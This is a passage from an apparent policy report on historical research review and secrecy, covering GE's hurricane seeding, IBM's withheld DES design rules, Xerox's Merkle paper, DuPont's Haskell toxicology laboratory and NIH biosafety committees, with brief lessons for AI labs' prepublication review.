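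The government later wrote such a rule. Project Stormfury, which seeded hurricanes for the Weather Bureau and the military from 1962, could treat a storm only if it had less than a 10% chance of hitting land within a day, even after a sudden turn like the one in 1947. This was a safety rule in the ordinary sense, because it depended on the risk to people on the coast. It was still modest. The 1947 hurricane took roughly a day and a half to reach Georgia, so the same rule might well have allowed that flight. But a written limit can be checked and tightened, and Stormfury's scientists could apply this one without asking a lawyer.

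### Langmuir's claims and the Weather Bureau

The contract did nothing about the other hazard, which was bad science backed by a famous name. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Langmuir wrote in Fortune in 1948 that people could probably prevent most hurricane damage "in one or two years". In July 1949 he ran a silver iodide generator on the ground near Albuquerque, on a day when the Weather Bureau had forecast no substantial rain. Two thunderstorms formed downwind, and he took credit for both and for rain from later storms.

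His largest experiment began that December near Socorro, New Mexico. A generator released silver iodide on a repeating schedule, for several hours at a time on a few days each week. Langmuir reasoned that if rainfall farther east began to rise and fall on the same schedule, the seeding must be the cause. In October 1950 he told the National Academy of Sciences, meeting at GE's new laboratories, that this one generator had changed the weather over much of the United States.

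GE's legal precautions fit this experiment poorly. They dealt with aircraft, and Langmuir now attributed his widest effects to a machine on the ground. A careful reviewer would have raised concerns whether or not he was right. If he was, he was altering the rainfall of millions of people without their consent, and someone should have considered the floods. If he was wrong, a GE scientist was making a false claim about national weather on GE premises. Langmuir had by then stepped down as associate director of the laboratory, which may have made him harder to restrain, though it is not clear that anyone tried.

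GE's publicity office and its lawyers had conflicting aims. Blanchard remembered that the company's news bureau sent out releases frequently and that the scientists had no control over the resulting stories. Some stories made people at the Weather Bureau so angry that, he joked, they were ready to come to Schenectady and wrestle Langmuir. Repeated announcements of GE's power over the weather would also give future plaintiffs strong evidence against the company, so the lawyers had their own reason to ask for more restraint.

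Francis Reichelderfer, chief of the Weather Bureau, was careful in public, but in his private notes he wrote that "the standards of American science have suffered" from Langmuir's indiscretions, and that farmers and others had wasted hundreds of thousands of dollars on rain that would have fallen anyway. Meteorologists were generally unimpressed by GE's photographs of grooves in clouds, which, as Invention & Technology explains, did not show what was happening inside them. A seeded cloud might also have been about to rain anyway. After the hurricane, Reichelderfer had three of his staff look for an unseeded storm with a similar track. They found one and published it, and partly as a result, the threats of lawsuits against GE faded.

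The Bureau also made nearly 200 seeding runs of its own over two years. It credited seeding with rain only when no other cloud nearby was raining, and concluded that the method was "of relatively little economic importance". This test was strict enough to miss a small but real effect. In 1956 a presidential committee reported up to 15% more precipitation from winter seeding over western mountains, though it found too little evidence for seeding in other conditions. The evidence for Langmuir's claim about national weather was much weaker. An independent group assembled by the American Meteorological Society found his correlation too weak to show cause and effect. The historian James Fleming, in *The pathological history of weather and climate modification* (2006), judged that promising discoveries at GE had quickly given way to unsupportable claims.

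Langmuir never conceded that his critics were right. *Weather Physics*, in Physics Today, reported that when Project Cirrus was ending in 1952, the Office of Naval Research gave GE a separate one-year contract for him to extend his work on weather movements over long distances. GE would have been wrong to forbid him to publish, since other scientists had to see his statistics before they could reject them. But the company could have asked a few meteorologists to read his analysis before its news bureau promoted the results. The review would have taken a few weeks, and the Weather Bureau had been offering the criticisms it would have raised for years.

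## IBM and Xerox: cryptography research and requests for secrecy

General Electric could remove the risk from its seeding flights by grounding the planes, but at IBM and Xerox the research itself was harmless, and the worry was what readers might do with the results. Both companies worked on cryptography, the design of codes that keep messages secret. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign governments' codes and protects American ones, preferred that some of this work stay unpublished. IBM kept a code-breaking method secret for 18 years. Xerox decided in 1989 not to publish a paper on new codes, but an outsider got hold of it and sent it to more than 8,000 computer sites.

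### How differential cryptanalysis works

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between its cash machines and a central computer. Without protection, a thief who tapped the line could record the message authorising a withdrawal and resend it until the machine was empty. IBM's solution became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 for its unclassified data. Coppersmith (1994), a member of the IBM team, gives the fullest account of its design in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*.

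DES scrambles a 64-bit block in 16 rounds, using a secret 56-bit key. Each round mixes in some of the key and then passes the data through eight small lookup tables, called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. The tables are the same for everybody, so only the key is secret.

The mixing step flips a data bit wherever the matching key bit is 1. Cryptographers call this operation XOR and write it ⊕. Suppose an attacker can get encryptions of two messages that differ in a few chosen bits. The key flips the same positions in both messages, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. For message bits a and b and a key bit k, (a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b. The attacker can therefore know how the two inputs to a table differ without knowing anything about the key.

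The tables do not hide that difference completely. For any given input difference, the 64 possible inputs to a table form 32 pairs, and their outputs can differ in 16 ways. A perfectly even table would produce each output difference from two pairs. In one of the DES tables, a certain input difference leads to only eight of the 16, and one of those comes from eight pairs, so an attacker who predicts it will be right a quarter of the time. The attacker makes a prediction like this for every round, then collects encrypted pairs until one has the predicted final difference. That pair reveals information about the key. This method is known as differential cryptanalysis, and IBM's staff called it the "T attack".

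All the bets have to succeed together, so their probabilities multiply. According to Coppersmith, IBM's team knew of the attack by 1974 and designed DES to make the product tiny. Under one rule, no output difference could come from more than eight of the 32 pairs. Other rules made a small difference in one table spread to several tables in the next round. The attacker's best remaining pattern uses three neighbouring tables in every second round, and the designers arranged the tables to limit its chance of success in each of those rounds to 7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32, or about 1 in 234. With some shortcuts at the beginning and end, the attacker needs the pattern to hold for 12 rounds, six of which involve those tables, so the chance of success is 1 in 234⁶, or about 1 in 160 trillion.

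An attacker would need roughly that many chosen messages, more than 1,000 terabytes in total, and a machine holding the secret key would have to encrypt all of them. Trying every possible key takes more calculations, about 72 quadrillion, but attackers can do those on their own computers. Coppersmith reasonably concluded that the attack was no practical threat to DES.

### IBM's secret and the suspicion it caused

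The government published the whole DES algorithm, but IBM withheld the reasons for its design. Coppersmith wrote that publishing the design rules would have revealed differential cryptanalysis, an attack that works against many other ciphers. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the rules secret to protect the United States' advantage over other countries in cryptography.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), a summary of a classified study, describes a September 1977 workshop at which experts judged DES sound but complained that IBM would not share all its design criteria. IBM replied that the NSA's tests had turned up sensitive information and that the agency had asked the company not to discuss it. Many people suspected a "trap door", a hidden weakness that only the NSA could use, and outsiders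 had no way to tell whether the secrecy had a more innocent explanation.

The committee concluded that the NSA had not tampered with the design but had convinced IBM that a shorter key would be enough. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) reports that the key was cut from 128 bits to 56 and concludes that this clearly weakened the cipher. The critics were therefore right about the key, whose length anyone could see. They were wrong about the tables, but they had no way to check what the tables were for. The committee could do little to reassure them because it had classified the evidence.

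Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two researchers in Israel, began working on the same attack in 1988 and published it in the early 1990s. Biham and Shamir (1993) reported in the preface to *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that Coppersmith had told the story shortly before the book went to the publisher. They asked him whether the attack was the strongest his team had known about, and he refused to say.

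DES was strong because of what IBM knew about differential cryptanalysis, not because IBM kept it secret. DES still held up well against the technique once it was public, so publishing the design rules in 1977 would have done the standard little harm. Perhaps the NSA would have opposed the hardened design if IBM had insisted on explaining it, in which case secrecy made a better standard possible. Otherwise, secrecy mainly benefited the NSA, which had more than a decade in which it could presumably use the technique on foreign ciphers whose designers had never heard of it.

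This harmed those designers and their customers. Biham and Shamir found that almost any change to the structure of DES made it much weaker, and that a version with eight rounds instead of 16 could be broken in two minutes on a personal computer. Several people had meanwhile borrowed from DES to build faster ciphers, without knowing which features they had to keep. The Japanese company NTT proposed an eight-round cipher called FEAL, and differential cryptanalysis worked against that too. Anyone else who had found the attack in secret, including a hostile government, could have used it against people who relied on such ciphers.

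Secrecy may also have made DES weaker. Mitsuru Matsui later developed a related attack, linear cryptanalysis, which needs less data. Coppersmith described a stricter rule for the tables that would have given better protection, but as far as he could remember, the team had not used it. An outside mathematician who saw the original list of rules might have suggested it. A group at Stanford was interested enough to work out several of IBM's rules from the finished tables in 1976.

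### A voluntary review for other researchers

The NSA could talk privately with IBM, but it had no such arrangement with the growing number of university cryptographers. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) described the disputes that followed. In 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to warn that papers at a coming symposium might break export law. The Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own. The symposium went ahead, and professors presented some of their students' papers so that their universities would support them. Then the Patent Office ordered George Davida of the University of Wisconsin to keep an encryption device secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It gave no reason, end date or route of appeal, and withdrew the order in June 1978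 after public protests.

In 1980 the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to find a better approach. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They considered compulsory review but rejected it, partly because they could not judge how much secrecy the country needed. None had sought a security clearance, so they had to rely on what the NSA told them.

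Under the scheme they recommended instead, an author would send a paper to the NSA at the same time as to a journal. The agency would return it promptly and explain any requested cut, change or delay "to the extent feasible". An author who disagreed could go to a panel of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals would not have to take part, and those that did could ignore the result.

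By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and judged two sensitive. Everyone involved was satisfied with how those two cases ended. In 1989 an NSA spokeswoman said the agency approved about 93% of the papers it received, compared with about 96% in those first two years. ACM (1994), a society of computer scientists, reported that the two-year experiment was still running after 14 years. It found that some authors had withheld papers at the agency's request and others had made minor changes, but that there had been few requests and no lasting damage to research. The National Research Council agreed two years later, but it cited the ACM report, so its agreement adds little independent evidence.

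These figures cover only papers that people chose to submit. A cryptographer who distrusted the NSA could decline to submit a paper, and one who feared trouble could move to another subject. High approval rates therefore can't show that the scheme had no chilling effect or that it caught the dangerous papers. They do show that a reviewer with strong reasons to want secrecy could approve most of the papers it saw, at least when submission was voluntary.

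Davida was the only member of the study group to dissent. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one and that the NSA would use the group's report to argue for more control. The scheme was still voluntary in 1996, so his fear of compulsion had not come true by then. His first objection has held up better, because differential cryptanalysis is general mathematics that was also a practical way to attack commercial ciphers.

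The NSA worried that a single "blockbuster" paper, reporting a radical breakthrough, might slip through and do serious damage. Sending papers to the agency and a journal at the same time made this more likely, since the journal's referees would already have copies by the time the agency objected. An average approval rate does not measure this risk, because a scheme that handles 999 papers well can still fail if the thousandth matters more than all the others. Biham and Shamir's work was arguably such a paper, and they were in Israel, where an American request for voluntary restraint carried little weight.

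The National Science Foundation, which paid for much of the university research, set a firmer requirement in a grant it approved in December 1980. The cryptographer Leonard Adleman had to report results that might need classification and delay publishing them for up to 60 days during a review. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology objected to the same wording in a colleague's grant. It said the clause was unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts. MIT and the foundation then negotiated a milder version.

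Wallerstein cautioned against copying the voluntary scheme in other sciences. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who mostly knew one another and published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood the subject as well as they did. According to *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (Sean, 2015), a post on a security company's blog, Bobby Inman, who ran the agency when the scheme began, eventually decided he had worried too much about academic cryptography.

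### Xerox and the Merkle paper

By 1989, Ralph Merkle of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center had designed two ciphers, Khufu and Khafre, and a function called Snefru that reduces a long file to a short fingerprint, so that users can tell whether someone has altered the file. IBM had built DES to run on special chips, and Merkle estimated that in software it was five to ten times slower than an equally secure cipher designed for software. His own ciphers could encrypt 4 to 8 million bits a second on a workstation, which would have made good encryption cheap for anyone with a computer. The NSA feared that such advances would make foreign messages harder to read.

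Merkle's draft also criticised IBM's secrecy. He saw no particular reason to suspect a trap door in DES, but he thought designers should publish the rules for their tables and prove that they had followed them.

With Xerox's permission, Merkle sent the draft to a few colleagues for comments. Markoff (1989) reported in *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* that the company also showed the draft to government officials when applying for a licence to export a program. Xerox then decided not to publish. One of the reviewers, unhappy that the NSA had apparently restricted the paper, passed a copy to John Gilmore, a computer consultant in San Francisco.

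On 13 July Gilmore posted the paper on Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion groups. In the accompanying message, *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available*, Gilmore (1989) also offered printed copies for $10 each. Export rules exempted information that any member of the public could buy, so the sale supported his argument that he could legally send the paper abroad.

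The people involved gave incompatible explanations of why Xerox had held the paper back:

- Gilmore wrote that Merkle had telephoned him that day with the news, and that the NSA had threatened to stop buying from a division of Xerox. He later gave Markoff a milder version, in which people close to the company said it was afraid of losing the agency's business.
- Xerox executives said that the NSA had reviewed the paper and asked the company not to publish it. William Spencer, the vice-president for research, nevertheless called the refusal a business decision that "had nothing to do with N.S.A. pressure".
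- The NSA's spokeswoman said the agency had no record of reviewing the paper.
- Merkle replied on Usenet within a day that he fully supported Xerox's decision, and that the NSA had never suggested the company would suffer for publishing. He asked people to stop distributing the draft.

Some Usenet readers doubted that Merkle had written his reply, but Markoff also reported that Merkle had sent a letter disagreeing with Gilmore. Xerox's two statements are compatible if the agency, a large customer, expressed a preference and the company went along with it without needing to be threatened. The agency's statement is harder to reconcile with Xerox's. One possible explanation is that the paper reached the NSA through the export application, on which the agency would have advised other departments, and never entered the records of the voluntary scheme.

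Nobody at Xerox said publicly what would have to change before the paper could appear, so an outsider can't tell whether the company was protecting national security, its sales to the NSA or a future product. The voluntary scheme's safeguards, which gave authors reasons and an appeal against the NSA, were little use here because Xerox had made the decision and the author said that he agreed with it.

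Dennis Ritchie, who co-created Unix at Bell Labs, complained on Usenet that everyone was arguing about the NSA and ignoring the injury to Merkle. Steven Bellovin, a computer security researcher, pointed out that the paper was not Gilmore's to distribute and that researchers do not normally circulate other people's drafts. They had a good point, because if colleagues leak drafts, companies will probably stop letting their researchers send them out, and authors will lose the criticism they need. Xerox said it would not sue, and Gilmore faced no criminal charge.

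The paper's release may have helped people who would otherwise have trusted its designs. Merkle had advised readers to wait a year or two after publication before using them, so that other cryptographers could look for faults. Biham and Shamir found an attack that worked against Snefru and against versions of Khafre with a limited number of rounds. IBM's designers had known of that kind of attack for 15 years when Merkle circulated his draft.

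### When a lab can hold back a result

IBM was able to keep its secret because very few people knew it. Coppersmith named ten developers, besides some consultants and the NSA, and no draft was circulating among outside colleagues. Xerox decided to withhold its paper after people outside the company had been reading it for months, and by then any one of them could make it public. A company that wants the option of secrecy has to decide before anyone outside sees a draft, and the same applies to prepublication review at AI companies.

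IBM also benefited because nobody else was close to the discovery. Outsiders took about 14 years to start publishing similar ideas, and then several groups did so within a few years. A frontier AI lab that finds a general way around the safeguards on language models will probably have much less time, because far more people are looking. A delay of a few months may still be worthwhile if the lab uses it to repair its own models.

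The case for secrecy also depends on how the result will be used. IBM could build protection against the attack into DES without telling customers what it was for. Merkle's ciphers were themselves a form of protection, and the public could sensibly rely on them only after independent experts had tried to break them. Keeping such ciphers secret delays both their use and the discovery of their faults.

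IBM does not appear to have set a date for reconsidering its silence, and Coppersmith explained the design only after others had published the attack. IBM also could not warn other cipher designers without giving up the advantage that the NSA wanted to keep. An AI lab that withholds an attack for safety reasons does not face this conflict, so it can warn other developers privately, give them time to fix their models, and tell its own researchers when they may publish.

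## DuPont: a safety laboratory paid by the company it judged

The chemical company DuPont hired scientists to look for dangers in its own products, whereas General Electric's reviewers were lawyers and IBM took advice from an intelligence agency. In January 1935 DuPont opened the Haskell Laboratory of Industrial Toxicology near Wilmington, Delaware. One of the first scientists there, the pathologist Wilhelm Hueper, showed that a chemical from the company's dye works caused bladder tumours in dogs. DuPont dismissed him in late 1937 and went on using the chemical until 1955.

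### Why DuPont wanted its own toxicologists

DuPont began as an explosives maker and expanded into many other chemicals after the First World War. *Haskell's Mission*, a DuPont brochure from about 1980, describes the illnesses that followed. Carbon disulfide was poisoning workers who made cellophane and rayon, and workers who made a lead additive for petrol risked lead poisoning. In the early 1930s, doctors also found an unusual number of bladder tumours among dye workers. George Gehrmann, the medical director, recommended a laboratory to prevent such problems.

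The board agreed in July 1934, according to Hagley Library's guide to the laboratory's papers, *Haskell Laboratory for Toxicology and Industrial Medicine records*. The laboratory started with nine staff. Within a year its managers were complaining that vapours from neighbouring chemical plants contaminated their experiments.

A company's own toxicologists can test a compound before outsiders know it exists, while engineers can still redesign the process. According to the brochure, a long feeding study at Haskell led DuPont to drop a chemical that had worked well as a flame retardant for synthetic fibres. But dropping a new compound usually costs much less than closing a working plant.

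Lammot du Pont, the company's president, expected trouble when he dedicated the laboratory in 1935. He said the operating department would ask why the laboratory didn't "produce something", and the sales department would object to "data that might make our customers believe our products are 'unsafe'". He was sure the world would eventually recognise the laboratory's value. In the passage DuPont later reprinted, he promised determination but did not say who would decide when the laboratory and a department disagreed.

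### Hueper's warning

The danger to dye workers was already public. The German surgeon Ludwig Rehn had reported bladder cancer among them in 1895, and the International Labour Office published a booklet on the disease in 1921. *The Cause of Industrial Cancer* (1921), published in The Hospital, described the booklet to English-speaking readers.

Hueper was a German-born pathologist at the University of Pennsylvania. *Workers Died of Dyes* (Nabavizadeh, Amend and Breyer, 2021) quotes an interview in which he said that he visited DuPont's dye works and in 1932 wrote to a member of the du Pont family whom he knew. He warned that the workers would develop bladder cancer, as dye workers in Europe had. The company first replied, through his boss, that none of its workers had cancer. About four months later, Gehrmann and DuPont's research director came to Philadelphia and told him they had found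 26 cases. *Cancer Pioneer's Prediction Came True* (Sawyer, 1976) reports that Hueper gave the number as 23 when he told the story to the Washington Post.

Both accounts of the letter and the first denial rely on Hueper's recollection, but Gehrmann's figures confirm the outbreak. At a symposium in 1933, Gehrmann reported 25 cases among 532 workers whose bladders doctors had examined, and he published the figure the next year. DuPont then hired Hueper, which counts in the company's favour, since managers who only wanted to hide the problem would be unlikely to have employed the man who had predicted it.

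### The dog experiments

Dye workers handled several related chemicals, so a count of sick workers could not show which one caused bladder tumours. DuPont's doctors suspected three, including beta-naphthylamine, an ingredient of coal-tar dyes. Scientists elsewhere had given chemicals of this family to rabbits and mice without producing such tumours. Hueper chose dogs because he thought they processed the chemicals much as people do.

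Hueper gave beta-naphthylamine to 16 female dogs, by injection and by mouth, for two to three years, and kept four other dogs as controls. Thirteen of the 16 developed bladder tumours. According to Nabavizadeh and colleagues, these were the first bladder tumours that a cancer-causing chemical had produced in an animal experiment. Hueper, Wiley and Wolfe published the results in 1938 as *Experimental production of bladder tumors in dogs by administration of beta-naphthylamine*. Decades later, a laboratory at another chemical company, ICI, repeated the test on beagles. *Lifetime carcinogenicity study of 1- and 2-naphthylamine in dogs* (Purchase, Kalinowski and colleagues, 1981) reported that every dog given the pure chemical had bladder cancer within 34 months.

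### Hueper's dismissal

DuPont dismissed Hueper before the paper came out. Nabavizadeh and colleagues wrote that he had asked to see the dye plant and found dyestuffs scattered all over it. He reported this to executives, who restricted his access. The company also obstructed his attempts to publish the animal results. These claims come from a 1988 article by the epidemiologist David Michaels, and the details of the visit presumably come from Hueper himself.

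People at DuPont remembered him differently. About 50 years later John Zapp, a retired director of the laboratory, testified that Hueper had been a "difficult, troublesome employee wherever he worked", according to the Center for Public Integrity's *High bladder cancer rate shrouds New York plant*. In 1976 a company spokesman told the Washington Post that DuPont considered this period of its history "tragic" and that people could debate "whether we took longer than we should have to take action". He also said the company had told its workers about the hazards, and he disputed Hueper's claim that it had published nothing on the subject. Gehrmann's paper shows that the spokesman was at least partly right about publication, and whatever obstruction Hueper met did not keep the dog study out of print for long.

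Zapp's description may also have been fair. Hueper moved to the National Cancer Institute in 1948, and John Heller, the institute's former head, told the Post that Hueper was usually right, but "the way he was right was wrong". Neither side's account settles why DuPont dismissed him. A reviewer who keeps reporting bad news will often annoy colleagues, so a company can nearly always find a complaint about his manner. If the managers he criticises can dismiss him, outsiders will have trouble telling whether they did so because of his manner or his findings.

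### Seventeen more years of beta-naphthylamine

By 1938 DuPont had sick workers and an animal experiment that pointed to one chemical, beta-naphthylamine. In 1947 one of its medical directors wrote to Calco, another dye maker, warning that "approximately 100%" of the original group who made the chemical had developed bladder tumours. Michaels quotes the letter in his book *Doubt Is Their Product*. He recalls that Calco workers who sued DuPont had to give up because the letter proved DuPont had warned their employer. DuPont's medical staff could warn a customer of the danger while their own company went on making the chemical.

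DuPont later counted 339 bladder cancers among 2,000 workers exposed between 1919 and 1955, or about 17%. If it had stopped making beta-naphthylamine in 1938, when Hueper published, it could have spared everyone who started the work after that, though it would not have prevented all the cancers. Badger's 1950s review, *Miscellaneous Chemical Carcinogens*, put the average delay before a tumour appeared at 16 years, so many of the men who later fell ill had already handled the chemical by 1938. Badger also noted that many large chemical companies had stopped making it, so DuPont was probably not much slower than its competitors.

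The same tension arose over ortho-toluidine, a related chemical that DuPont sold to the tyre maker Goodyear. In 1975 Haskell's assistant director wrote in a confidential memo that the company should regard it as a suspected carcinogen, the kind of finding that Lammot du Pont had expected the sales department to dislike. The Center for Public Integrity reported that DuPont took two more years to write to its customers. Federal investigators later confirmed 50 bladder cancers among workers at a Goodyear plant in New York State, nearly three times the expected number. DuPont said its communications had been "commensurate with the state of scientific knowledge". An earlier letter might not have achieved much, because Goodyear took another 13 years to reduce exposure significantly.

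### PFOA and the duty to report

DuPont was not obliged to send Hueper's results to any regulator. Since the 1970s, the Toxic Substances Control Act has required chemical companies to tell the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if they learn that a substance presents a substantial risk. DuPont's handling of PFOA, a chemical it had used since 1951 to make Teflon products in West Virginia, shows how such a requirement can fail.

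EPA staff set out what DuPont knew in a memorandum explaining their case. In 1981 DuPont studied pregnant workers and their babies and obtained the first direct evidence that PFOA crosses the human placenta. In 1987 it understood that tap water in homes near the plant contained more PFOA than its own guideline of one part per billion, and later tests confirmed this. In 1997 EPA asked DuPont, under a waste permit, for "known toxicological information" about PFOA. DuPont's reply left out the 1981 blood results.

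EPA learned of them in March 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained company documents while suing DuPont over drinking water. In 2004 he sent the agency blood test results from 12 people who lived near the plant. Their PFOA levels ranged from 15.7 to 128 parts per billion, compared with a national average of about 5.

An earlier amnesty had failed to bring out the 1981 results. In 1991 EPA invited companies to search their own files for unreported risks and settle on limited terms, which left each company to decide what counted as a finding. DuPont submitted a *1971 Haskell Laboratory Report* under the programme in October 1992 and signed a settlement in 1996, but the placenta data stayed in its files.

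For the 1981 placenta data alone, the maximum penalty was about $183.8 million, based on 5,709 days at $25,000 and 1,495 days at $27,500. EPA doubted that it could win that much. If a judge had counted only the five years before the complaint, the maximum would have been $16.6 million. If the judge had decided that the missing data did not directly disrupt EPA's work, it would have been $6.1 million. EPA (2005) announced that DuPont would pay $10.25 million for all eight alleged violations, the largest administrative penalty in the agency's history, and spend $6.25 million on research and school projects. The $10.25 million averages about $1,400 for each of the 7,204 days that the placenta data went unreported.

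DuPont settled "without any admission of liability", as ENR's *DuPont to Pay $10 Million Penalty in Settlement with EPA* reported. A spokesperson said the company had interpreted the reporting rules differently from EPA, according to *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* (2005). DuPont had been ready to argue that the 1981 data only confirmed animal results it had already submitted. That was a weak reason to withhold the data, because EPA had no other human data on the question. DuPont had a better case on the tap water, because EPA had issued so many notices about its amnesty that the judge said she had "great difficulty making sense" of the terms.

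EPA's memorandum shows that people inside DuPont collected the right evidence and that regulators got the most important part of it 20 years late, from an opposing lawyer. Because the memorandum treats DuPont as a single party, it can't show whether a company toxicologist argued for reporting and lost.

### What would have protected the reviewers?

Hueper understood the hazard as well as anyone in the country. He later wrote the first textbook on occupational cancer (Sellers, *Discovering Environmental Cancer*, 1997). But DuPont's management decided whether he could enter the plant, what he could publish, whether he kept his job and whether the plant kept running. An AI company's safety team is in a similar position if product managers can refuse it access to a model and its members can reach the public only by resigning or relying on whistleblower law.

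Guaranteed access to the plant would probably have helped workers soonest. A manager can clean up spilled dust without giving up the product, and an inspector who returns regularly can check that the dust is gone. Job security would have kept Hueper at Haskell, but it would not have made anyone act on his reports. A right to publish would not have been enough, because DuPont continued production for 17 years after the dog study was published.

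The power to stop work might have changed much more. If Haskell could have halted work with beta-naphthylamine in 1938 until the plant showed that workers no longer touched or breathed it, the dye business would have had to justify restarting. That power would need an appeals process, since toxicologists can be wrong and a needless shutdown puts people out of work. Its effect would also depend on who held it. Zapp knew by 1955 that ortho-toluidine caused tumours in rodents and chose not to have Haskell study it. He testified that he did not mind a chemical causing cancer in rats "if it doesn't bother the humans". A laboratory director with that view would probably not have halted work with the chemical, even if his job had been secure.

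The PFOA case is a strong argument for letting reviewers report outside the company. The law placed the duty to report on DuPont, so its managers and lawyers judged what qualified. If the scientists who ran the 1981 study had been required to send the results to EPA themselves, the agency would have had them two decades earlier. EPA might not have acted at once, but it later based drinking-water orders for the area partly on information gathered through the settlement. Enforcement also seems to have affected other companies. EPA said that industry had sent it significantly more risk information since the first complaint in 2004, though the agency had an interest in saying so.

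Company money is less of a problem if the company does not control the work. Under the settlement, DuPont paid for a $5 million study of whether nine of its products break down into PFOA. Independent laboratories had to do the tests, and an outside administrator ran a panel of scientists that the public could help nominate. In 2001, by contrast, DuPont turned Haskell into a business unit that would look harder for outside customers. Scientists at a laboratory that sells its tests may worry about losing a client, much as Hueper might have worried about losing his job.

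A reviewer who moves into government does not necessarily become independent. Hueper accused officials at the National Cancer Institute of trying to censor his papers and restrict his lectures. He said they justified at least one act of censorship as necessary for "harmonious relations with industrial management".

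## Biosafety committees: how experiments are sorted for review

DuPont's toxicologists could show that a chemical was dangerous, but their managers decided whether the company kept using it. In the 1970s, genetic engineers accepted a more powerful form of review before their work was known to have made anyone ill. Under guidelines NIH first issued in 1976, universities that receive its funding for genetic engineering must have a committee that approves the riskier experiments before they start. Researchers can begin many of the other experiments without asking anyone.

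### From a voluntary pause to local committees

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut up DNA from different organisms, join the pieces and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, inside a bacterium. An open letter from scientists in the field, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, noted that researchers had already copied frog DNA this way. The bacterium was usually *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, so an altered strain that escaped might conceivably settle in people.

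The biochemist Paul Berg had gathered seven colleagues at MIT in April 1974 to discuss the danger, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In a letter published in Science that July, they asked for a pause on only two types of experiment, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. One was giving bacteria a kind of drug resistance that their species did not already have. The other was joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. They also wrote that scientists should not "undertake lightly" any plan to link animal DNA to plasmids, since many animal cells contain sequences also found in tumour viruses. They asked for no limits on other work, so the letter was already a rough form of tiered review.

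Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine reports that everyone observed the pause. Scientists were presumably more willing to comply because the request was narrow and Berg's group had promised a conference to decide what came next.

That conference took place in February 1975 at Asilomar in California, with about 150 scientists and some lawyers. Time's *Doomsday* described the moratorium as a stopgap, and *Trust in Science* says the participants refined the ban and partly lifted it. Most experiments could resume with precautions that matched their estimated danger. The precautions were physical, such as sealed cabinets, or biological, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. NIH followed the same approach in its 1976 guidelines and made them a condition of its grants.

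At first, NIH staff and a national panel, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, reviewed much of the work. When NIH revised its guidelines in 1978, it handed most of these reviews to the institutions' own committees. A local committee knows the building and the people, and its researchers don't have to wait behind proposals from the rest of the country. But it belongs to an institution that wants the research done, so it matters a lot who sits on it.

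### Four tiers

In the current guidelines, NIH (2024) lists six categories of experiment, which amount to four tiers:

| Tier | What must happen before the start | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National and local approval | NIH and the local committee both approve | Making a microbe resistant to a drug that doctors need against it; working with genes for the most lethal toxins |
| Local approval | The committee approves | Altering microbes that cause human disease; growing more than 10 litres of modified culture; gene transfer into people, which also needs any other required approvals |
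| Notice at the start | The researcher files a registration document as the work begins, and the committee reviews it afterwards | Creating genetically modified mice that need only basic containment |
| Exempt | Nothing under these guidelines | Many experiments with standard laboratory strains of bacteria and yeast; buying genetically modified mice |

An experiment that fits both the exempt list and the list of experiments requiring local approval or notice is usually exempt. An exemption doesn't override the rules for national approval or for gene transfer into people.

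An experiment that fits none of the other lists falls into the notice tier, so the default favours the researcher. However, a committee cannot authorise an experiment that the guidelines do not explicitly cover until NIH has set the precautions for it. It isn't obvious how these rules fit together. Perhaps NIH meant the default for unlisted work of a familiar kind and the restriction for new kinds of work.

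The guidelines also define the start of an experiment as the moment the researcher puts the recombinant or synthetic DNA into an organism, cell or virus. She can design the whole project and buy the equipment before then.

The tiers determine who must agree to an experiment, and a separate scale determines the precautions. NIH divides microbes into four risk groups. Group 1 microbes are not associated with disease in healthy adults, while group 4 microbes are likely to cause serious or fatal disease for which there is usually no treatment. Laboratories operate at one of four biosafety levels, from basic practice to maximum containment. Reviewers use the risk group as a starting point for choosing the level, but they must also consider what the researcher plans to do. Dengue virus, for example, can be grown in culture at level 2, but NIH recommends stricter containment for infecting animals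 with it.

### Three experiments

Suppose a student wants to make bacteria glow green by giving them a jellyfish gene. She uses K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that is on the exempt list, so she can start right away without registering. If she later wants to grow more than 10 litres of the bacteria, she needs the committee's approval first.

A second researcher wants to create mice with an added human gene to study diabetes. The mice need only basic containment, so he signs a registration document, files it on the day he starts and continues working while the committee reviews it. He could have bought the same mice from a supplier without telling the committee. A year later he decides to infect them with a modified bacterium from risk group 2, which covers microbes that rarely cause serious disease. He has to submit this change and wait for approval before he makes it.

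A third researcher studies how a dangerous bacterium becomes resistant to treatment and proposes to make it resistant to a drug that doctors rely on. The species is not known to acquire this resistance naturally. If the committee isn't sure whether the experiment needs national approval, it can ask NIH to decide. If the experiment needs approval, the researcher applies to NIH with the committee's agreement, and NIH publishes the proposal for at least 15 days of public comment. NIH should also consider whether the drug is the main treatment for a particular group, such as children or pregnant women. If the NIH director approves the experiment, NIH sets the containment conditions and publishes its decision with replies to the comments. The local committee must also approve the experiment.

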